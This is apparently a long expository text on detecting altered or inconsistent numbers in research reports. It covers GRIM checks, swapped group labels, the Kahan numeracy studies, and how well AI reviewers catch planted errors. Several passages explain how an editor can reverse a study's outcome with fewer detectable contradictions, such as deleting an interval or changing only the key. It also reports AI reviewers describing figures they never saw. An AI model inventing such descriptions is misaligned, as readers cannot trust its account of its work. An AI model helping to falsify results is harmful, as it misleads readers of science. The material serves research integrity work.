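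### Interactions

An interaction term allows the effect of one variable to depend on another. Suppose the sleep researchers had also recorded how many cups of coffee each person drank per day, X, and fitted the model

y = a + bT + cX + dTX.

Substituting 1 − T* for T gives

y = (a + b) − bT* + (c + d)X − dT*X.

The coefficient on coffee changes from c to c + d, although the editor meant to reverse only the treatment. This happens because c is the effect of coffee in the group coded 0, which is now the other group. The table shows both ways of reversing an invented set of coefficients.

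| Term | Original | Groups exchanged | Scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 4.94 | 5.24 | 3.06 |
| Group | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Coffee | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Group × coffee | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

In the original, the treatment improves sleep by 0.30 points for people who drink no coffee and by 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.90 points for people who drink three cups. If an editor changes only the group coefficient to −0.30, the treatment still improves sleep by 0.30 points for people who drink three cups.

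The new coefficient on coffee is easy to calculate but its standard error is not. The formula is

SE(c + d) = √(SE(c)² + SE(d)² + 2 × Cov(c, d)),

where the covariance, Cov(c, d), measures how far errors in the two estimates tend to go together. Published tables rarely include it. If SE(c) is 0.10 and SE(d) is 0.15, the new standard error could be anything from 0.05 to 0.25. The new coefficient of −0.25 would then have a t between −5 and −1, so the editor cannot tell how many stars it should get.

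An exception is a model with only these four terms and ordinary standard errors, because fitting it amounts to drawing a separate line through each group's data. The two coffee slopes then come from different people and their errors are unrelated, which reduces the formula to √(SE(d)² − SE(c)²), or 0.11. Even so, because the printed figures are rounded, t could be anywhere from 1.96 to 2.60 in size, a range that includes the significance threshold of 2.01 for 46 degrees of freedom. Many published models also include a variable whose effect is the same in both groups, such as age. The shortcut fails for these models, and the editor has to refit them.

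Reversing the scale requires no covariance, since every standard error stays the same. But coffee then appears to improve sleep, which a reviewer could fairly doubt even though the arithmetic is sound. An editor without the data can avoid both problems by leaving the numbers alone and changing the key, so that T is 1 for controls and 0 for treated people. The coefficients and standard errors then remain correct under the new labels.

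### What has to agree with an exchanged label

An editor who swaps the group names to reverse a finding can't swap them everywhere. If she also swaps them in the methods section, the "control" group receives the treatment and sleeps better, which is the original finding with the group names swapped. She has to keep the original names where the report describes what each group received and swap them where it describes the people and their results.

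| Part of the report | Sign of an incomplete exchange | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline table | Final mean minus baseline mean does not give the printed change | Subtraction, if the report prints changes; otherwise the data file |
| Group sizes | A mean stands beside the wrong number of people | Comparing tables; sometimes GRIM |
| Dropout counts | Starters minus dropouts do not give the number analysed | Subtraction |
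| Figures | The higher bar or curve has the old name | Comparing the figure with the table |
| Abstract and direction words | "Improved" where the table shows harm | Reading |
| Code | The line that names the groups contradicts the tables | Reading the code |
| Data file | The group means come out the other way round | Recalculating the means |

Some of these checks cannot detect a swap when the groups are alike. In the sleep trial, each group has 25 people, so nobody could tell from the sizes that the means had been swapped. If there had been 26 treated people with a mean of 4.85 and 24 controls with a mean of 4.04, swapping the means but not the sizes would fail GRIM, because 24 whole-number ratings cannot have a mean of 4.85. Different starting sizes can likewise expose swapped dropout counts. If 30 people started the treatment and 5 left, while 27 started as controls and 2 left, both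 groups would end with 25. Swapping only the dropout counts would leave 28 and 22, which would not match the reported 25 in each group.

An unchanged baseline table does not necessarily contradict the rest of the report. If the groups are the same size and the report compares only final ratings, any 25 people could have given either set of ratings. A contradiction appears only if the report also prints changes from baseline or the reader has the data file.

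Spotting other mismatches requires knowing how trials work. An average of six therapy sessions, for example, cannot belong to a control group that had no sessions. Side effects are harder to judge because people on a placebo report them too, but a reader who knows the drug may recognise its usual pattern under the wrong group's name. Readers also need to know which end of a scale is good. On the St George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which measures how lung disease affects daily life, a higher score is worse, so a drop in the mean is an improvement.

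Researchers also reverse scales for sound reasons. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) reversed the answers to a six-point question on equality in the labour market before running the regression. A reader who misses the sentence reporting the reversal would misread the sign of a correct coefficient.

Sometimes the mistake happens before anyone writes the report. Retraction Watch describes a series of papers on personality and political attitudes in which the researchers had read the coding of the attitude items backwards. They corrected three papers and submitted a correction to a fourth, but maintained that their main conclusions still stood because these were about whether personality causes political attitudes, not how the two are linked. The *Corrigendum to The nature of the relationship between personality* thanks the *Journal of Personality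 and Social Psychology* for raising the possibility of a coding error. That query led the researchers to a mistake in the codebook, which explains what each value in a data file means.

### Rerunning the analysis

A coding error swapped the two groups in a trial of a support programme for patients in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. HCPLive's *self care copd program lowered hospital readmissions* gave the original result, an average of 0.72 COPD-related acute events per patient in the programme (interval 0.45 to 0.97) and 1.40 with usual care (1.01 to 1.79). But according to the *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019), the researchers had recoded the group variable from "1, 2" to "0, 1" the wrong way round while preparing the data, so the 1.40 belonged to the programme group. NEJM Journal Watch, which had summarised the trial as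 a success, later reported that the programme did harm.

A reader could not have detected the error from those two means and intervals, because either group could have had either result. Matching the results to the correct groups required the code and the original group assignments.

Swapping the printed group labels would not have corrected the quality-of-life result. In the original report, scores fell by 1.53 points in the programme, an improvement, and rose by 5.44 points with usual care. If the swap had been the only change, the corrected difference would have had the opposite sign and the same p-value. Instead, the corrected difference was 5.18 points (interval −2.15 to 12.51, p = .11) and no longer significant. The notice refers to "detected errors" in the plural and to additional analyses, so something else had probably changed as well.

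The interval and p-value in the corrected result also don't match. The interval's width implies a standard error of 3.74 and a p of about .17, but the reported p is .11. The two could differ because they come from different methods.

An experimenter who has the data can use the same mechanism on purpose by swapping the group codes at the start of the analysis and rerunning everything. This updates the tables, figures, intercepts, interactions and their standard errors together. She still has to rewrite the abstract and any words that describe the direction of an effect by hand, and deal with details that apply to only one group, such as therapy sessions. Methods that draw random samples, such as the bootstrap, may also give slightly different results when rerun. If p moves from .049 to .051, the two versions differ in significance as well as direction.

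### Kahan's exchanged column headings

When a study summary consists of a short story and four counts, it has few other details that a changed label could contradict. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) used such a summary to test whether people read data differently when the answer suits their politics. The polling company YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults in 2013, and each saw one of four versions of a problem about a fictional experiment. In two versions, participants judged whether a new skin cream made rashes better or worse. In the other two, they judged whether banning concealed handguns made crime fall or rise.

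The two versions of each problem had the same counts, and only the column headings changed places. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses the same counts to explain the task:

| | Rash got worse (or better) | Rash got better (or worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The correct method compares proportions. Of the people who used the cream, 223 of 298 (75%) are in the first column, compared with 107 of 128 (84%) of those who did not. If the first column is headed "got worse", the cream helped, and if it is headed "got better", the cream did harm. Swapping the headings changes the odds ratio for getting worse from 0.58 to its reciprocal, 1.71, but the chi-square statistic (3.94) and p-value (.047) stay the same.

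Kahan and colleagues picked counts so that two shortcuts would give the wrong answer, which 59% of the participants chose. Comparing 223 with 75 leaves out the people who did not use the cream, and comparing 223 with 107 leaves out the sizes of the groups.

The participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Kahan and colleagues expected the gap between liberals and conservatives to widen as numeracy rose, because they thought numerate people would do the harder calculation mainly when the shortcut gave an answer that threatened their political identity. If political disagreement about evidence comes from poor understanding, the gap should shrink instead.

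The results fitted that prediction. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points (±10). Political outlook made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream.

Even when the counts are identical, readers of every political outlook may find one conclusion more believable than the other. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave similar problems to 1,114 people. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in some problems the proportion of correct answers differed strongly between the "increase" and "decrease" versions. Comparing only the two versions might have made the difference look like political bias. Kahan's design avoids that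 problem by comparing people of opposing views on the same version.

### Later replications

Most later studies found that people read political data in favour of their own side, but few found that numeracy makes this worse. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found the general bias but not the effect of numeracy. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog (2017), where Kahan also wrote, disputed that their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued elsewhere that failures to replicate the effect might come from small samples that did not represent typical Americans.

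To meet that objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original researchers, when asked beforehand, agreed that the panel was good enough. They kept Kahan's counts, varied the rows instead of the column headings, and added four topics to gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

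People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and the estimated interaction between numeracy and political fit was close to zero (0.002, p = .94). For gun control alone, the bias was larger among the less numerate half, the opposite of Kahan's result, but the interaction was not significant (p = .089). Political fit still made a difference of 8.1 points after adjustment for what people already thought about the policy's effects, so prior beliefs could not fully explain the bias.

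Some of the intervals in this paper fail a consistency check. The coefficient for numeracy is 0.111, which lies outside its interval of 0.035 to 0.077. The interval for the interaction ends at 0.0043, which should almost certainly be 0.043, since that would centre the interval on the estimate and fit the p-value. The interaction is close to zero even with that correction, so the main conclusion still holds.

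Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. They count a preregistered study by Persson and colleagues as mixed, while Strömbäck and colleagues, three of whom worked on that study, call it unsuccessful. Strömbäck's own study of about 1,200 Swedes had mixed results. Higher numeracy went with less bias on refugees and crime but more bias on gender quotas and company profits.

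That study did not use reversed versions, so the correct answers were always that crime had fallen and that companies with quotas had done worse. A group that scored lower on one of these problems might have been worse at reading tables in general, and only a neutral problem about skin lotion checked for this. Swapping the headings, as Kahan did, would have tested each group with both a welcome and an unwelcome answer. A later study of climate change, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, also found no link between numeracy and bias towards one's own side.

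The difficulty of the calculation seems to matter more. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism. Participants again did better when the correct answer suited their ideology. Explaining how to calculate the percentages reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. The explanation in the paper mistakenly gives 17/14 = 16% instead of 17/104 = 16%. If participants saw the same error, it may have made the explanation less helpful.

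Language models may not behave like Kahan's participants. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) ran four other experiments on political reasoning with ten models and found no strong positive correlation between the models' answers and people's. They dropped 18 of the 40 comparisons because the models left too many questions unanswered, and they did not test the table of counts. Yang's experiment with alcohol and vaccination is closer to Kahan's because it also changed the names and kept the numbers, but its agents had to analyse a whole dataset rather than read four counts.

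## What AI reviewers and agents catch in edited papers

A contradiction in one of two matched copies distorts the comparison only if it changes what the reviewer writes. For that to happen with an AI reviewer, the system has to be able to run the check that exposes the edit, run it without being asked, and put the result in the review.

Suppose a copy of the sleep trial gives means of 3.28 and 4.04 but still prints a difference of 0.80. A current language model will almost always subtract correctly if asked for the difference between the means. If asked for a review, it may comment on the small sample and the single-item rating and never subtract, or it may subtract, treat the mismatch as a typing error and leave it out of the review. The two reviews would look the same. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can ask for the calculation in a separate run and read the log of commands behind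 the review.

### An agent's checking routine

A full check of a report has five steps:

1. Extract the numbers. The agent copies each number with its label, its location and the sample size that goes with it. It should store the numbers as text, because software that turns 0.80 into 0.8 makes the rounding interval ten times as wide.
2. Identify the data and the test. The agent finds out whether the ratings are whole numbers, how many items went into each score, which t-test the researchers ran, whether the p-value is two-tailed, and whether the figures in brackets are standard errors or SDs.
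3. Choose the checks that apply. For the sleep trial, these are GRIM and GRIMMER for the two groups, a recomputed t and p, the centre and width of the confidence interval, and a comparison of the abstract with the table. If the researchers had measured sleep in fractions of a minute, GRIM would drop out.
4. Compute with rounding. The agent runs code that finds the lowest and highest result the printed digits allow.
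5. Return to the source. If a check fails, the agent rereads the page to rule out a copying mistake and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a note about corrected p-values. Only then does it report the numbers, where they stand and the calculation.

Extraction is a weak point even in systems built for it. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a platform that grades medical studies. The platform uses fixed rules to collect a paper with its trial registration and protocol, then uses language-model agents to extract whatever requires interpretation and link each fact to a passage. When Vowels and Cummins compared the extracted values with experts' labels in published trial reports, the platform got 21 of 22 p-values right, but only 37 of 46 effect sizes, 35 of 46 summary statistics, 19 of 30 confidence intervals and 10 of 16 percentages. If those mistakes were independent, a check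 that needs both an effect size and its confidence interval would have both right only about half the time. Some of the mismatches reflect ambiguous labels, since 88 of the 120 numerical passages contained more than one number.

Kurate graded 4,347 papers on eight qualities, including statistical power and selective reporting, but not on whether a paper's numbers agree with one another. *metacheck*, an R package by DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues, does check this, using text search, R code and optional language-model queries. Scienceverse, the project behind the package, lists modules that compare p-values with test statistics, check effect sizes in t-tests and F-tests, and look for p-values reported as exactly zero. The package's manual, Scienceverse's *metacheck* (2026), lists statcheck among the software the package imports, so Metacheck probably misses what statcheck misses, such as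 results in tables.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a program that tests claims in machine-learning papers against the papers' own tables. An agent first rewrites each claim as a formal rule. One paper, for example, claimed that its method trained a language model 8.4 times as fast as a rival, so the rule required the ratio of two training times in the table to round to 8.4. The times were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66, and the paper's authors confirmed the error.

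Eight claims contradicted the evidence on file. In four of them, the mistake was in the structured file that software had compiled from the paper, so anyone who reported all eight without checking the papers would have been wrong about half. Only 54 of the 243 claims could be turned into a faithful rule with evidence to test it.

### Alharbi's 145 planted errors

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested what AI reviewers catch when the prompt does not tell them to look for errors. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The papers were too recent to have been in the models' training data.

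Each error was a find-and-replace edit that contradicted evidence elsewhere in the paper. A language model proposed the edits, software screened them, and a further review confirmed that a reader could detect them. Some changed a number in the abstract or introduction, such as a 2.25x speed-up that became 2.5x in one place only. Others reversed a conclusion or trend, or changed a figure's description so that it no longer matched the figure.

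Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers three times in each condition. Pixtral-Large also judged the reviews, counting an error as detected only if the review identified both its location and what was wrong. A human check of 63 of these judgments confirmed 92.1% of them.

The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. They detected 22.2% when also instructed to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that references to figures and tables matched their content.

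The instruction gave the models no new tool and no information about the paper, so the additional errors they caught were ones they could already find but had not looked for or had not reported. The cause of the remaining misses is harder to identify, because Alharbi did not test whether the models could recognise a contradiction when asked about individual passages.

The rates varied greatly by type of error. The table shows those for the ordinary prompt.

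| Type of error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid p-value or statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Changed number | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 145 errors | 18% | 14% | 11% | 6% |

The models most often caught errors that can be spotted without calculation. In Alharbi's example of an invalid statistical claim, the edit adds "(p = 0.08)" to a sentence that says a method "significantly outperforms the baseline". A reader only has to know the usual threshold of .05. A changed number is harder to catch because the reader has to remember or look up the same quantity many pages away.

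Reversed trends most closely resemble a badly made outcome-reversed copy. In one example, "accuracy improves with depth" becomes "accuracy degrades with depth", while the tables still show the improvement. An editor who changed "improved" to "worsened" in the sleep trial's abstract but left the means unchanged would create the same contradiction. Neither model caught any of these errors, with or without the figures.

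Adding the figures lowered detection overall but raised the models' scores for the papers. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received. A comment on a figure or table is therefore poor evidence that the model checked it.

These results come from two models that were no longer new in 2026. Pixtral's version number, 2411, refers to November 2024. Pixtral may also have had an advantage over Qwen because it had proposed the errors and judged the reviews.

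### Reviews of original and edited papers

Dycke and Gurevych also compared reviews of original and edited papers in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, but they compared whole reviews rather than looking for a particular comment. They used 133 accepted papers from AI conferences. GPT-4o-mini traced how each paper's results supported its conclusions and how the conclusions supported its main finding. It then broke one of these links and revised the affected passages to match.

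In one paper, an edit changed a finding that a system beat certain rivals into a claim that it beat "all existing models". In another, an edit added a further 7% gain that nobody had measured to a conclusion about a 5% gain in accuracy. In a third, an edit changed ChatGPT's consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, and the revised result described it as slightly lower. GRIM and similar checks would not flag a lone score like this one. A reader could catch the edit only by noticing that the paper's conclusions no longer followed from the table.

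The process produced 391 flawed copies. Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 copies from ten papers and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. They often disagreed about soundness, though, scoring 0.20 for agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another 540 copies had harmless edits, such as British spelling, a different layout or small language mistakes.

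Twelve automatic reviewers, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and models trained on real peer reviews, then assessed the papers. Dycke and Gurevych measured how much each review discussed soundness, how positive it was and what score it gave. The flawed logic did not change any of these measures significantly more than the harmless edits did, for any reviewer.

To check that their measures could register a reaction, they also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. Across all edits, the difference between its reactions to flawed and harmless edits averaged 1.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the best real system. A system that reacted this strongly to only one flawed copy in ten would average about 0.17. The real systems therefore did not detect the flaws reliably, but they could still have caught a few, as Alharbi's models did.

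Reviews of an original paper and a harmlessly edited copy shared only 27% to 57% of their assertions, depending on the system. Someone who compares one review of each outcome-reversed copy will therefore find many differences unrelated to the outcome. Separating the effect of the finding from this variation requires averaging over many reviews.

### Newer models and dedicated error checkers

Later models have done much better, although in different tests. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 that looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second GPT-5 pass removes likely false alarms. The team planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that its members had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them on average. It found 61.9% of the errors in tables and figures.

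The team also measured false alarms, which few of these studies do. In 60 published papers, the checker reported 316 mistakes, and human reviewers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). The reviewers were members of the team, and they had selected papers in which the checker reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so the share could differ elsewhere.

Across 2,500 published AI papers, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. More than half concerned mathematics, and only 9.3% were in tables or figures. An experimenter who copies a published paper and reverses its outcome should therefore expect the original to contain mistakes, and should correct them in both versions or in neither.

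Psychology papers are closer to the sleep trial because they use rating scales and significance tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten of them. GPT-5.5 caught 71 in its best setting, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and the commercial tools Refine.ink and Reviewer3 caught 57 and 30. All the systems together caught 93. Combining different models helped more than rerunning the same model, which found no additional errors.

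Litvak's first version of the test was too easy because the models found the basic mistakes he had inserted. He made it harder by deleting information as well, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

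This suggests that an editor who cannot calculate the new confidence interval would attract less attention by deleting the old one than by leaving it, although the missing interval would still be a flaw.

The planted errors also concerned matters such as causal inference and generalisability, so the 71 catches do not give a detection rate for numerical contradictions. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in its best setting, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were false alarms. A language model matched comments to planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the matches.

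We can't attribute the whole gap between Alharbi's 12.1% and these rates to better models, because Bianchi and colleagues asked their checker to look only for mistakes, and each study planted different errors. But if newer reviewers do catch more, careless editing becomes a bigger problem for matched copies. At a 12% detection rate, a stray contradiction in one copy adds about one justified complaint to every eight reviews. At 71%, it would add nearly six.

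### Calculators and code

No reviewer in these experiments is described as able to run code, which the fourth step of the routine calls for. A calculator did not help in the closest test, by He and colleagues, who planted 553 errors in tables from two machine-learning papers. Some edits swapped the new method's number with the baseline's, and others changed one number just enough to reverse the claimed comparison. The language model gpt-6-luna received each claim, already split into the comparisons it required, along with the relevant numbers. It caught 342 errors (62%) without a calculator and 319 (58%) with one.

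The rule-based program caught all 553 edits and raised no false alarms on 19 sound examples. This perfect score is less impressive than it looks because He and colleagues had kept only edits that made a claim arithmetically false, and they gave the program that claim as a formal rule.

The scoring also put the language model at a disadvantage. For 265 of the errors, the unedited table already contradicted another part of the claim, and the model got no credit for finding the new contradiction if it cited only the old one. Its answers had a length limit, and failed attempts counted as misses. However, the task left out most of the routine, since the model did not have to extract any numbers or choose a check, and it still missed about four errors in ten.

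An agent that can run code can still choose the wrong calculation. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 425 datasets from economics, biology and medicine, each with a question to answer by a hypothesis test. The agents could run R but had to select the test themselves. In one task, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in its output but still ran a linear regression. The regression gave a significant result that depended on those values, whereas a rank-based test found no significant association. Both analyses ran without errors. An agent checking reported statistics must similarly decide whether GRIM applies to a mean or which t-test to recompute.

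Most of the planted-error tests also gave reviewers few chances to use the checks in this reference. Apart from Litvak's, they used AI papers, which tend to report accuracy scores and running times and seldom give a t statistic with its degrees of freedom. GRIM can still check some of these figures. For example, no system can answer exactly 87.3% of 500 questions correctly. But the studies do not report how often reviewers did this kind of calculation.

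A limited search found no experiment in which researchers planted numerical errors in papers with classical statistics and gave a 2026 frontier model a code tool to find them. One possible exception is *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, by Nguyen and colleagues. According to Litvak, they planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and their best system found 71.6% of the errors, but he does not mention whether it could run code.

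The published detection rates therefore mostly measure how well models notice contradictions by reading. They should not reassure an editor who has left an impossible mean in a table. An agent with a code tool can run GRIM in a few lines, so it could catch such errors far more often if it chooses to run the test.

### Misplaced numbers and invented tables

Code helps little when every number is real but some describe the wrong thing, as when someone edits a label. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found 53 unsupported numbers in agent-written papers, and 47 of them were real numbers that described the wrong thing. In one case, a paper reported the standard deviation from another experiment as the error of its proposed method.

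Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the files for each printed value, but this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage around each number and the three best matches from the files. The model recognised 95% of the properly supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

They got better results from a rule-based checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. It accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but it also failed to confirm about half of the supported ones. The two methods worked best together. On claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were supported.

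*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of work on research agents, describes a similar pattern. Automated verifiers with access to execution logs detected nearly all planted failures in how experiments were run, but fewer inconsistencies between a paper and its code. To find such an inconsistency, a verifier has to work out which part of the code a sentence describes. The same difficulty arises if an outcome-reversed copy comes with the original data file. An agent may find 4.84 in the file without checking whether it belongs to the group named in the edited table.

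Another kind of detector looks for tables that a language model has invented from scratch. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) used GPT-4o to generate 976 papers on language technology with made-up results, and collected 1,012 genuine papers on similar topics. Their main clue is how well another language model predicts a table's digits compared with its headings and row labels. Invented tables tend to have conventional headings but digits that are unusual for such a table. Genuine tables also show more regular differences and percentage changes between neighbouring values.

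The detector ranked an invented paper above a genuine one 98.7% of the time, and 88.3% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the invented papers. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye scored 66%. Every result in the invented papers was made up, but a hand edit changes only a few cells in a table whose other digits come from real measurements, so most of the clues would still suggest a genuine table.

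## What a failed check says about where an error came from

A reader who finds a contradiction in a report may conclude that someone altered the results. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The reported numbers conflict.
2. Therefore at least one of them is wrong.
3. The wrong number used to be right, and someone changed it.
4. That person meant to mislead.

A check can fail because the checker misread a table or chose the wrong test. It can also fail because software extracted the numbers incorrectly, as happened in half of the contradictions that He and colleagues found.

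Two numbers can also seem to conflict when both are right, as when a researcher corrects a p-value for multiple tests without saying so. Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, quote a trial report that says 23 of 57 patients (42%) were taking a heart drug. That fraction is 40%, but if the researchers lacked this information for two patients, the correct percentage would be 23/55, or 42%. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, mention missing data as an innocent explanation for such mismatches. A worse explanation is that someone moved patients between groups. They point out that readers cannot tell from the report alone which is true.

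Sometimes a number is wrong because nobody updated it. Suppose 27 people received the treatment in the sleep trial, the researchers excluded two of them from the analysis, and the table still lists 27. The mean of 4.84 for the remaining 25 then fails GRIM, because 27 whole-number ratings can average 4.81 or 4.85 but nothing in between. Brown and Heathers traced some of the impossible means they found to wrong sample sizes of this kind.

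Even a changed number may be a typing mistake. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001, where the researcher meant to type 12.03. The recomputed p is .31, so statcheck would report a decision error even though the printed p-value is correct.

### How probable an edit is after a flag

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone edited a number, given that a check flagged it. The following figures are an illustration, since nobody knows how many published p-values people have edited. Suppose the share is 1%, and a check catches 90% of the edits. Suppose it also flags 9.7% of the other p-values, which is the share that statcheck flagged in psychology. Then

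P(edited | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.097) = 0.086.

Out of 10,000 p-values, the check would flag 90 of the 100 edited ones and about 960 of the 9,900 others. Edits would account for only 90 of about 1,050 flags, or about 9%. A pass would be more informative in this example, because only 10 of the roughly 8,950 p-values that passed would have been edited, or about one in 900.

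The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. Nuijten and colleagues cite a survey in which about 20% of psychologists admitted to rounding p-values down, which suggests that deliberate edits are not rare. But the survey counted people, not edits, and someone who admitted to rounding down may have done it only once.

How strongly a failed check suggests a hand edit also depends on how often innocent results fail it. Only 1.4% of the p-values in psychology were decision errors, where recomputing the p-value changes whether the result is significant. If someone edits results to change their significance, a check for decision errors alone might still catch 90% of the edits while flagging far fewer innocent results.

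| Assumed share of edited p-values | Probability of an edit after any mismatch | Probability of an edit after a decision error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 1% | 9% | 39% |
| 10% | 51% | 88% |

These are all probabilities that someone typed in a change. The probability that they intended to mislead is lower, because people also make hand edits in good faith, for example to fix what they believe is a typing error.

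### Several flags from one wrong number

In the illustration, a flag multiplies the odds of an edit by 0.90/0.097, or about 9.3. Only if flags are independent of one another, both among edited results and among unedited ones, is it valid to multiply by 9.3 for each flag. Five flags would then raise the probability of an edit from 1% to 99.9%.

Suppose a typist swaps two digits in the sleep trial and prints the treated mean as 4.48 instead of 4.84. The mean and SD now fail GRIMMER, and the printed difference, t, p and confidence interval all disagree with the values recomputed from the group summaries. One slip has caused all five flags. After the first flag, the other four are almost certain to follow whether the wrong mean came from a slip or from fraud, so the probability of an edit stays near 9%.

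The extra flags help locate the error because all five involve the treated mean, while the difference, standard error, t, p and interval agree with one another. Changing the mean back to 4.84 removes every flag, so the mean is the most likely source of the error.

Flags on unrelated results add more, but they are not fully independent either, because a careless team or a faulty spreadsheet can produce many errors in one article. Nuijten and colleagues' figures suggest that errors do cluster this way. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the median article with readable tests had 19 of them, and on average 9% of an article's p-values were inconsistent. If errors occurred at random, an article with 19 tests would have an 83% chance of containing at least one, but only 57.6% of articles did. Some articles had few tests, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of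 it.

### Retracted and unretracted trials

The example of the 23 patients comes from a blinded comparison of retracted and unretracted trial reports. Cole and colleagues picked 50 retracted reports at random from PubMed, a database of medical articles, and paired each with the preceding unretracted trial in the same journal. They removed all traces of retraction, and three scientists then searched the 100 reports for discrepancies, defined as mathematical or logical contradictions. A discrepancy counted only if all three and a senior colleague agreed on it.

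They found 348 discrepancies in the 50 retracted reports and 131 in the 50 unretracted ones. At least one discrepancy appeared in 42 of the retracted reports and 24 of the unretracted ones. A cut-off of three or more discrepancies correctly flagged 35 of the retracted reports (a sensitivity of 70%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the others (a specificity of 66%).

Discrepancies are therefore a real but weak warning sign. Reaching the cut-off roughly doubles the odds that a report was retracted (0.70/0.34 = 2.1). Half of the reports in this sample were retracted, so 35 of the 52 that reached the cut-off were retracted ones. If only 1% of trial reports deserved retraction, reaching the cut-off would raise the probability that a report deserved it from 1% to 2%.

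Retraction is also a poor indicator of alteration. Journals had retracted 23 of the 50 reports for misconduct, and the rest for errors, plagiarism, duplicate publication or unclear reasons. At least one discrepancy appeared in 19 of the 23 misconduct cases (83%) and 23 of the 27 others (85%). The groups are small and these percentages ignore how many discrepancies each report had, but they give no sign that finding a discrepancy distinguishes misconduct from other reasons for retraction.

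Cole and colleagues suggest that journals respond to discrepancies by publishing them and asking for the data on individual patients. Researchers who have made a simple copying error can then correct it quickly. A refusal might be informative, since Nuijten and colleagues cite a study that linked failure to share data with more reporting errors. But researchers may have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting patients' privacy.

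The anaesthetist John Carlisle screened more than 5,000 trials in eight journals by testing whether random assignment could plausibly have produced the reported differences between groups at the start. According to Retraction Watch (2017), he found suspect data in about 2% of them but could not tell misconduct from sloppiness. KQED reports that he flagged 11 of the 934 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that the journal resolved ten of these cases within a week of contacting the researchers. Carlisle was wrong about five of the ten, and the researchers had made terminology errors in the other five.

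A wrong label alone can cause such a flag. Suppose two groups of 25 people have mean ages of 41 and 43, each with an SD of 10. The standard error of each mean is 2. If the table reports that 2 as the SD, the ordinary two-year gap appears to have a p-value of about .001.

The eleventh flag was a large Spanish trial of Mediterranean diets, which had a serious problem. The Nutrition Source's *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication* explains that the journal retracted the trial in 2018 because the researchers had randomised some participants incorrectly, and published a reanalysis the same day. None of the 11 explanations involved someone editing a result.

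### What 260 readers missed

The number of discrepancies flagged in a report also depends on how hard people look for them. In the comparison of retracted trials, for 299 of the 479 discrepancies, only one of the three scientists had spotted the problem.

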